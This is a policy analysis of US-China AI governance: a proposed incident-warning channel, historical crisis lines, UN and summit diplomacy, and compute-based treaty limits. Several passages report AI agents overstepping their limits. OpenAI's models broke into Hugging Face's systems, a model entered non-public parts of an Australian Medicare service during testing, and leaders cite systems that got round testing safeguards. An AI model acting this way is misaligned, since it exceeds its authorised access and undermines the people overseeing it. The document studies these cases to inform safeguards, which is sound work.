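Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical system that is better than people across a very broad range of fields. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would go unused until someone built such a system. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so under his usage the channel could also cover problems with less advanced systems, such as a faulty chatbot.

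China's Foreign Ministry avoided an argument about this by telling reporters that it "respects" the American term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply was polite but commits China to nothing. In November, Xinhua's report on Bessent's speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), still described him as talking about "artificial intelligence". The officials evidently know that they mean the same technology. The difference in terms would matter mainly if a government wanted an excuse not to report something.

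The two sides may also want different things from the arrangement. On 28 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether Beijing had moved towards the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and alerts. According to Sputnik's *Chinese Foreign Ministry on the China-US AI Dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Beijing therefore treats the dialogue as an addition to its larger effort to govern AI through the United Nations. The Trump administration rejects that effort, so the bilateral talks are its main route for discussing AI risks with China.

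### What the governments have not settled

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries still have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and no common idea of how to respond to one. EconoTimes reports that he worried one side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments have at least four choices to make, and they could be cautious or ambitious in each.

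| Undecided | Cautious version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count | Serious harm to the other country | Near misses and harm to third countries too |
| Who must notify | The government whose company was running the model | Whichever government learns of it first |
| How fast | After officials have established what happened | Within hours, with corrections later |
| What may be withheld | Anything a government calls secret | Only details that would help someone repeat the attack |

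The cautious version, in which a government waits until its officials are certain, would be easy to sign but seldom useful. Waiting is especially risky with AI agents, which can do a great deal of damage in the days an investigation takes. A government could instead send two messages. The first, sent within a few hours, would report that something had gone wrong, who was running the system and whether it had stopped. The second would explain the cause once it was known.

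Deciding who must notify is hard because many Chinese companies publish models that anyone can download. If a criminal in Brazil uses one to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government and the company that trained the model may both be unaware of it. Assigning the duty to the country where a model was developed would make China responsible for reporting incidents it cannot see. A more practical rule would assign it to the government of the country where the model was running, or whose company was operating it.

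Governments agreed on a similar reporting system for nuclear accidents after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Their convention requires a state to give immediate notice of an accident if radiation may cross its border and affect safety in another state. The notice must include the nature, time and exact place of the accident. Reporting an accident with nuclear weapons is voluntary, which made it easier for nuclear powers to join. The United States and China are both parties. An AI version could use the same trigger, an accident that may spread across a border, and leave out military systems at first. However, other countries can measure radiation, which is how Swedish instruments exposed Chernobyl, while a failed AI test inside a company may leave nothing for outsiders to find.

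### The Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts other developers' AI models. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The team then used an open model from China.

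The intrusion happened before the two governments agreed on the channel, so neither had to report it. Whether they would have to report a similar case now depends on which American description of the channel is used. In September, Bessent proposed notices for incidents that affect national security, which might not include an attack by one American company's software on another American company. His November version covered serious incidents involving a country's own models, so the United States would have to report a case like this if officials considered it serious. China would have nothing to report under either version, since its only connection to the intrusion was that the defenders chose to use a Chinese model.

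A third possible test is harm to the other country, which would depend on what the intruders reached. Many Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had altered one of those models, people in China who downloaded it could have been running sabotaged software, and Beijing would have had good reason to want to know quickly.

A short report would have revealed little that did not soon become public. It could have named the two companies, given the time of the break-in and stated that no American agency had ordered it. Chinese officials would most have wanted to check the last statement, but the report would have given them no way to. A full report would have explained what the agents were meant to do, how they got in and why nobody stopped them sooner. Chinese laboratories could have used it to avoid the same mistake. They could also have learned how capable OpenAI's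 agents were at hacking and perhaps how to copy the attack. OpenAI would have had commercial reasons to object, and American intelligence agencies would probably have objected too.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that is not sensitive, according to EconoTimes. For this incident, that might have meant describing the kind of safeguard that failed but not the weakness the agents used. Even this would require the company to tell its own government first. Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the incident, "not a bunch of agents", and that the laboratories could slow down at any time, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal. But blaming a company afterwards does not ensure that it will report an incident to the Treasury promptly.

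In a second OpenAI incident, in June 2026, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and testing. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. The incident shows a different gap in a strictly bilateral channel, since Australia would depend on other arrangements while the United States might have to consider whether to warn China, which was not affected. Because the damage was apparently slight, the channel would cover the incident only if the governments decided to report near misses. They would have good reason to do so. Near misses are more common than disasters and less embarrassing to admit, so reporting them would give officials practice.

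### How a warning lowers the risk

Suppose Chinese engineers discover that AI agents on American servers have broken into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance it was an accident and an 80% chance it was a deliberate attack. Washington then sends a message saying that a company has lost control of its agents.

How much the message should reassure them depends on how often Washington would send it falsely. Suppose Washington would send a notice after 90% of accidents and a false one after 30% of deliberate attacks. The chance of an accident and a notice is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The chance of an attack and a false notice is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. Officials who receive the notice should therefore put the chance of an accident at 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If Washington would lie after only 5% of attacks, the figure rises to 82%.

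The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a message should contain something a liar would be reluctant to provide. Washington could name the company, send records of what the agents did, or announce the minute when it will shut them down so that the Chinese engineers can watch the attack stop. A warning sent before the victim has noticed anything would also be more convincing, because an attacker would hardly want to send one.

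With the same numbers, if no notice arrives, the chance that the incident was an accident falls from 20% to about 3%. Once a government has promised to report accidents, its rival will reasonably treat an unreported one as an attack. A channel that fails because an official is asleep or waiting for permission could therefore be more dangerous than no channel.

The Moscow-Washington hotline, the best-known crisis channel, shows how a government can use a message to explain something the other side can already see. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. It was a teletype link, despite its popular image as a red telephone. Written messages gave translators more time and made careless remarks less likely. Operators sent each other test messages every hour, so both governments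 knew that the line worked and that someone was at the other end.

In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, an American intelligence ship. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to the area and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Soviet forces could see aircraft leaving American carriers but not know their orders. Chinese engineers watching AI agents arrive from an American server would similarly not know what the agents had been instructed to do.

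The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with everyday behaviour that might cause the kind of emergency for which leaders had the hotline. American and Soviet warships had been following each other at close range, and each side's aircraft had been flying low over the other's ships. The agreement required crews to keep clear of each other, to use agreed signals, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missiles at the other side's ships. It did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail.

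Naval officers from the two countries also met every year to review the past year's incidents. They knew how ships handle, so they could argue about whether a captain had had room to turn. Dangerous encounters became less common, though it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the rules, since relations between the two governments were also better for much of the 1970s. But the navies kept meeting and using the agreement in the early 1980s, when relations were poor, which suggests they found it useful in itself.

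This is probably a better model for AI than the hotline. Presidents will seldom need to discuss a runaway agent, whereas engineers could review several failed tests a year. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking". The senior officials in charge are Bessent and He, who deal with finance and trade. They have the authority to make an agreement, but neither would know what to ask about a server log during an incident. Staff from CAISI, which already tests Chinese models, could ask those questions for the American side if Beijing were willing to deal with them.

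### When Beijing did not answer

The United States and China already have crisis lines, and their record is poor. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would speak to them. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

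On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Better equipment would not have helped in either case. In 2001 Chinese officials may have been unwilling to say anything before their leaders settled on a position. In 2023 the refusal was openly political, meant to show anger at the shooting. Some Chinese officials also object to crisis lines in principle, because they think making American patrols near China safer encourages the United States to send more.

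AI incidents may be easier to talk about. Either government could warn the other that a Chinese company had lost control of an AI agent without conceding anything over Taiwan or the South China Sea. But an AI intrusion into a power grid could easily become a political crisis, and the old habits might then return. Officials could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance that technical staff must confirm receipt of a warning within, say, an hour, even if they have no permission to discuss anything else. A duty officer could then reply before the Politburo had decided who was to blame.

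The two armed forces are also working on their own arrangement. They agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's list of the September outcomes. The governments will need to decide which channel to use if AI causes a military accident, because two offices that each have half the information could easily contradict one another.

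### Separating AI safety from trade

Negotiators left chip controls out of the September talks but kept some link between AI and trade. China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In his November speech, Bessent also presented the AI dialogue alongside the new boards for trade and investment, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports.

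Running the AI dialogue through the trade teams had practical advantages. The teams had reached their eighth round of talks, so they knew each other, and they had direct access to both presidents. An AI dialogue that had to build those contacts from nothing might have stalled, as the Geneva AI talks did. But if the tariff truce collapsed, the AI meetings could end with it, just when the two governments were most likely to suspect each other.

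China has cut off talks in this way before, giving up a means of avoiding accidents to protest about something else. In August 2022 it cancelled several military meetings after US House speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Supporters of linkage can reply that China has little reason to help with American safety concerns without getting something in return. Xi went to Washington wanting looser chip controls, but the September agreement didn't loosen them. On 12 November, China Daily's editorial *China-US Dialogue and Cooperation on AI Help Control Risks* (2026) complained that Washington was promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. A few days later, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine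 other countries. Asked about it, China's Foreign Ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" groups (Zeng, *Foreign Ministry: China and US in Communication on Leaders' Meeting*, 2026). From Beijing's point of view, the United States wants China to report its accidents while organising other countries to keep China behind.

That argument is reasonable for forms of cooperation that demand a lot of a government, but weak for warnings. Sending a notice that an agent has escaped demands very little, and the sender benefits too if the notice prevents retaliation. If governments traded warnings for concessions, one might withhold a warning to get a better offer. Loosening chip controls, by contrast, would affect China's supply of compute for years. American officials could not undo that if China later stopped sending notices, because the chips would already be in Chinese data centres.

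The events of November give some support to separation. Trump and Xi still talked about AI in Shenzhen despite the new American rule on overseas data centres, and Beijing did not announce that it would leave the dialogue. In 2022, by contrast, China had responded to a dispute by cancelling meetings. One case proves little, though, especially since both leaders wanted the summit to go well.

The United States and China would be sensible to keep the incident channel out of all other bargaining and negotiate over the rest. Testing methods, for instance, are valuable to the country that receives them, so either government might fairly ask for something in return for sharing its own.

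Even a separate channel is unavoidably connected to chip controls. If China admitted that one of its models had broken into a foreign network, American officials could cite the report as a reason to restrict Chinese companies further, and Chinese officials would then stop reporting. Pilots hid their mistakes for a similar reason, so the United States protects them from some penalties if they report promptly and did not break the rules on purpose. Trump and Xi could promise not to use incident reports as grounds for sanctions. But Trump could not make that promise for Congress, which came close to overturning the ZTE settlement in 2018.

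## Summits, the United Nations and China's new AI organisation

The incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, but an AI agent that escapes can do damage anywhere, and the two countries do not control everything that AI development needs. A wider group of states could agree on common tests, so that a developer would gain little by moving to a country with weaker rules. The group could also provide evidence about AI risks that does not come from either rival. Governments have worked on common tests and shared evidence since 2023, through AI summits and the United Nations, and China launched its own AI organisation in July 2026. These efforts have produced useful research and many declarations, but no limit on what either country builds.

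### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, and promised to study the risks together. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Although this was the friendliest of the summits, China was not part of that group, and the practical work stayed among the United States and its allies.

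| Summit | Signatories of the main government text | United States | China | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Dangers of the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Did not sign | Signed | Investment and wider access |
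| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Signed | Investment and use in developing countries |

The most specific promises came from companies. At the Seoul summit, 16 of them, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety plans stating how much risk would make them stop developing or releasing a model. More had joined by the Paris summit, according to Anthropic, one of the original signatories. But each company sets its own limit, and the pledge gives governments no power to penalise a company that later raises its limit.

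The French hosts dropped "safety" from the title and called their meeting the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, and the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance had attacked heavy regulation, while the British government wanted more in the statement about national security and how global governance would work. At Bletchley, governments had commissioned a scientific report on dangers such as catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Nearly 100 experts published it just before the French summit, but it did little to change the agenda.

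In New Delhi, the United States and China again both signed the summit declaration. The declaration was voluntary, and both governments could sign it because it committed them to little. India also counted more than $250 billion in pledges for AI infrastructure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is therefore weak evidence that the two governments had moved closer on safety.

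### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not government representatives. No country may have more than two members. Each year the panel summarises the research on AI's risks and benefits without telling governments what to do. Governments then discuss the findings at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in 2026 and moves to New York in 2027. Neither body's remit includes military AI or the pledges on human control of weapons.

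The United States did not block the plan in 2025, but in February 2026 it and Paraguay voted against the list of panel members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to two. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel still has two American and two Chinese members. They serve as individuals, so the White House cannot recall the Americans.

This mixture makes the panel useful. Chinese officials have reason to doubt an American government report on Chinese models, and American officials would treat a Chinese report the same way. Both might find it harder to dismiss a warning signed by scientists from both countries. In some of the game-theory models described earlier, governments agree on restraint more easily when they see a mutual race as more dangerous, so shared evidence could change what they are willing to agree to.

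It will not do so if one government has already made up its mind. The panel's co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the Security Council in September that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The same month, Trump dismissed concern about AI risks as a "hoax", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The panel also cannot require companies to share test results, and companies often have the most reason to keep the most worrying results private.

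The UN bodies also matter to many poorer countries because every member state has a place in them. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in writing. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the UN's annual debate, said 128 delegations raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022.

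### The Security Council session of September 2026

The Security Council is the only one of these bodies that can make rules binding on every country. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But the United States and China are both permanent members, so either can veto a resolution.

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to the *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work. The Council has since debated AI repeatedly and issued statements, according to *Aware but Unwired* (2026) by the NYU Center on International Cooperation. Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that France convened the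 first session focused on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026.

#### What the two chief executives asked for

Amodei argued that the risks were serious enough for the Council to address, not only technology or economy ministries. He asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, verification, and common standards for testing models and for dealing with misuse and loss of control. Roytburg reported that a global alert system would follow.

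OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted international standards. He asked for "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Such a system would go further than the bilateral channel because companies could use it directly and third countries could receive warnings.

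The biological weapons ban is the proposal most likely to appeal to both rivals. Neither the United States nor China gains if a terrorist group uses an AI model to make a virus, so this is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma. But a 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, and a second ban would add little unless it specified what governments must demand of AI companies. The Security Council could, for instance, extend its 2004 order to require every state to make developers test whether their models help users produce dangerous pathogens.

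Both men also said their companies would slow down if safety required it. ABC News noted that each company had released new models in the week since they first called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The releases are consistent with the promise, which applies only when a company finds a danger. But outsiders have to take the company's word that it has found none, and a foreign government has less reason than most to trust it.

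#### The objections

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, supported human control of AI and confidence-building measures, but he warned that controlling the pace of frontier AI development could become a form of "gatekeeping". He argued that if a few countries set the pace and restrict everyone else, the gap between them will grow and a safety policy will turn into technological exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He preferred to make these decisions in UN forums open to every country.

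The recent AI Diffusion Rule supports his objection, because it would have limited most countries' access to chips regardless of how they planned to use them. The objection is much weaker against Amodei's first step, because a ban on making biological weapons would not ration anyone's chips. It applies far more to proposals to limit the size of training runs, because countries that have already trained large models would keep them.

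Clement Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself, and he used the summer's intrusion to argue for open models. Roytburg pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, and that only a few rich companies could easily meet the testing requirements the two were proposing. Delangue has a commercial interest too, because Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing open models.

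His example shows that safeguards can get in the way of defenders, but it is not enough to justify open models. The developer of a closed model could give verified hospitals and security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and a skilled user can usually remove its safeguards. For most models, that risk is worth taking so that small companies and poor countries can adapt them. The risk is probably too great for a model that could guide someone through making a virus, which is another reason to begin with biological weapons instead of general limits.

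#### The American and Chinese replies

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to constrain it "with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "clique" in technology and making other countries take sides. He urged governments to promote open-source models, which is both a commercial and a diplomatic strategy for China.

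The two speeches make an ambitious resolution very unlikely. Washington objects to the structure itself. Beijing supports a UN role in principle, but it would have trouble accepting tests strict enough to keep some open models off the market, because much of its influence abroad depends on giving those models away.

### China's organisation and America's exports

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi later promoted it at a meeting of national leaders, according to Fudan University. The 29 founding countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, creating an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in the city, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

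The founders include 12 countries in Asia and 10 in Africa, along with Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America and Belarus, Russia and Serbia in Europe, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos are among the Asian members. No major Western democracy joined. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) recorded that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened in Shanghai the next day. Many governments therefore sent officials but did not sign.

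CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, described WAICO before the signing as a platform for cooperating on innovation and narrowing the digital divide between rich and poor countries. That describes a development agency rather than a regulator. Such an organisation could train officials or help a ministry adapt an open model to local languages. It could hardly inspect AI laboratories, and because its membership includes no American laboratory, any inspections would cover only one side of the rivalry. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. His attendance helped China present the organisation as a supplement to the United Nations rather than a rival.

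The United States is courting many of the same countries with a sales programme. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to offer a complete system: chips, data centres, cloud services, models, security and applications for fields such as health or farming. Each group names its target countries and who will build and run the data centres. The government can support the chosen groups with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy, but the groups must still obey export controls. In New Delhi, Kratsios added a plan to include the buying countries' own technology companies in the packages.

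| | China's WAICO | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|
| Form | An organisation that states join | Sales by groups of companies, with government support |
| Main offer | Cooperation, training and access to technology | The best chips and models as one package |
| Say for other countries | Membership of the body | Whatever they can negotiate as customers |
| Stated purpose | Narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries | Spreading American technology and reducing reliance on rivals |
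| Safety conditions for the sponsor's own laboratories | None announced | None |

Governments may find it easier to leave a Chinese AI supplier than an American one. Once a health ministry has downloaded an open Chinese model, it can run the model on any suitable machine, and Beijing cannot switch it off. A ministry that buys an American package gets stronger models and far more computing power, but it relies on American companies for service and on American officials for licences. China would struggle to match that hardware because its own developers are short of advanced chips.

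### Do these bodies sort countries into camps?

The membership lists suggest that most governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Brazil and Indonesia signed the Bletchley declaration alongside the United States and then helped found WAICO. Pakistan belongs to WAICO but wants the important decisions made at the United Nations. It is sensible for a country with little computing power of its own to accept Chinese training, buy American chips and vote at the United Nations.

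This works only as long as countries can join one group without losing access to the other. Brazil and Indonesia are also among the five countries that the American chip rule of November singled out. WAICO membership was not the stated reason, but Brazilian and Indonesian officials may wonder whether closer ties with Shanghai will delay their next licence. If Washington started treating WAICO members as unreliable customers, it would create the division that Fu says he opposes, and those members would need Chinese chips as well as Chinese models.

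If the United States offers Kenya cheaper data centres because China has offered free models, Kenyans benefit and nobody is less safe. Competition for customers becomes dangerous when it makes countries dependent on either power. China has already used rare earths to pressure Japan, and the United States has used chips in much the same way, so each has reason to fear what the other could do with control of a third country's hospitals, banks and government offices. In this way, the export programme and WAICO extend the security dilemma to third countries.

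Neither WAICO nor the American export programme does much to ease the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States is absent from WAICO, and the export programme aims to displace Chinese technology. The UN panel is more likely to help because it brings American and Chinese scientists together, though the American government opposes it. The summits brought together officials from both countries, but the summit texts became broader and less concerned with danger as more countries signed.

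### What middle powers can offer

In September 2026 a group of smaller states tried to act without waiting for the United States. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short paper on controlling the most advanced models. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* that Støre had recruited Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, by text message and had an answer within ten minutes.

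The heads of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Carney separately proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

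In November several governments followed this with a declaration in Paris. The Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments accepted that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They also described wider adoption of AI as a goal, which should make the declaration easier for companies to support than a call for a pause.

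#### Joint testing

These governments can contribute most through testing. Britain and the United States created AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. An international network of such institutes has since run joint exercises, led by Singapore and Japan among others, on how models and AI agents behave in different languages. China is not a member of the network. Singapore has come closest to bridging the gap. In 2025 it brought together US and Chinese researchers, who agreed on a list of priorities for safety research.

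A laboratory in Singapore could run the same test on an American and a Chinese model, so neither government would have to trust the other's examiners. Published scores that rank the two models would show each government how close the race is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that knowledge can encourage risk-taking. Testing whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping to make a pathogen would reveal less about who is ahead.

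The testers would still need the companies' permission. A company can withhold a model until the day it goes on sale, or keep its best model for its own researchers and never submit it for testing. The European Union has more leverage, because its law requires developers of the most powerful models sold there to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Few companies would give up a market of about 450 million people to avoid a test. But the law gives the EU far less leverage over a model that a company never sells.

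#### Supply chains

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which is home to the companies that make most high-bandwidth memory, could in theory join in refusing to supply any AI developer, American or Chinese, that will not accept independent tests.

In practice they would find it very hard to use that power against the United States. South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection, and Washington has already threatened to apply its own rules to Dutch chipmaking machines. If they enforced a condition only against China, Beijing would see it as another export control. Sharing records may be more useful than refusing to supply chips or machines. Chipmakers know how many advanced chips they produce and who buys them, so they could help an outside body estimate how much compute each country has.

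#### The Manchester Compact

Britain will lead the G20 in 2027. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said at the Security Council that Britain would put control of AI at the centre of its presidency and seek a single set of global standards. According to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*, his predecessor, Yvette Cooper, argued in July that Britain was well placed to bring countries together, though she expected less from Washington.

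On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham named the plan the "Manchester Compact". The proposed compact covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

The G20 is a promising place for an AI compact. Its members include the United States, China, India, the European Union and the African Union, as well as the WAICO founders Brazil, Indonesia and Russia, so it brings together countries that are divided in other forums. It is also small enough for leaders to bargain in person. But it works by consensus and cannot enforce its agreements. When the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same under Britain's presidency in 2027, though an AI compact would be much less useful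 without the country that makes the best models.

The compact's first two subjects should be the easiest, because both presidents have already endorsed human control in some form and their governments have agreed to set up an incident channel. Independent checks will be much harder, because they would let outsiders into the laboratories that each country regards as essential to its security. Britain's example does not help, because Burnham may have to ask Washington and Beijing for checks that British law does not yet require of companies in London. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

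## Proposals for limits on AI that each side could check

Independent checks are the hardest part of Burnham's proposed compact, partly because inspectors need something they can measure. Nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be before a company trains it, so most proposals for binding limits measure compute instead. Compute is practical to measure because chips are expensive physical objects, few companies make the best ones, and a large training run needs thousands of them.

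Researchers have proposed a treaty to halt the largest training runs, joint projects to replace the race, and a form of deterrence in which each country threatens to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Any of these would require the United States and China to know far more about each other's data centres than they do now. Inspectors could count chips fairly soon, but the tools for showing what a chip has computed are mostly still being researched.

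### How many chips a limit allows

A limit on AI training usually caps the number of arithmetic operations. Suppose the cap is 10^26. A chip that delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so reaching the cap in that time would take about 32,000 chips. A developer could also reach it with 16,000 chips in 180 days, so inspectors have to track total use over time as well as the size of a cluster.

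*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size. The highest of the four size limits is 1,000 times the lowest.

| Limit on one run | Chips needed for 90 days | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | About 320 | The draft treaty of 2025 described below |
| 10^25 | About 3,200 | Another of the four proposals; EU law also adds duties for models above this level |
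| 10^26 | About 32,000 | A US reporting rule of 2023, which Trump revoked in 2025 |
| 10^27 | About 320,000 | The other two proposals |

A fixed limit on computing operations becomes weaker as algorithms improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 10,700 next year and 3,600 the year after. In just over four years, developers could build the equivalent of today's 10^26-operation model without exceeding a limit of 10^24 operations. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

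A developer can also spread a run over many sites. Each site is then much harder to notice, though the run still needs at least as many chips. Thirty-two buildings with 1,000 chips each could replace one large data centre if the links between them were good enough. If slow links halved the chips' useful speed, the developer would need 64 buildings. Each would draw about a megawatt and have the kind of cooling equipment that Koopmanschap and Barten say is common on hospitals and supermarkets.

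### A treaty to halt the largest runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. The 2025 draft is an attempt to write the full text of an agreement led by the United States and China. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a similar moratorium in 2023, borrowing from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

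Both governments would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's V3 model used about 3 × 10^24, three times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Developers would have to show their code and data and use only methods on an approved list. People could keep using older models, but developers could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

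Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private owners. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China would start as the only members of the governing council, each with a veto.

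A government could try to cheat by keeping its chips in small groups. At the speed used above, 21 groups of 16 chips could together reach 10^24 operations in 90 days if the links between them were fast enough. They would cost about $10 million, a small sum for a government. The draft forbids linking groups in this way, but inspectors would still have to find the groups.

The United States would give up its lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and China would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Neither government seems likely to agree at present. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that armed forces want exactly the abilities that a pause would prevent. They expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by verification and the threat of force.

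The draft treaty provides for inspectors, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project. These provisions address the complaint about enforcement but not the one about motives. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade them. A leader who thinks the chance is tiny will not be persuaded, and better inspectors will not help, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching the treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are much closer to what the two governments have already begun.

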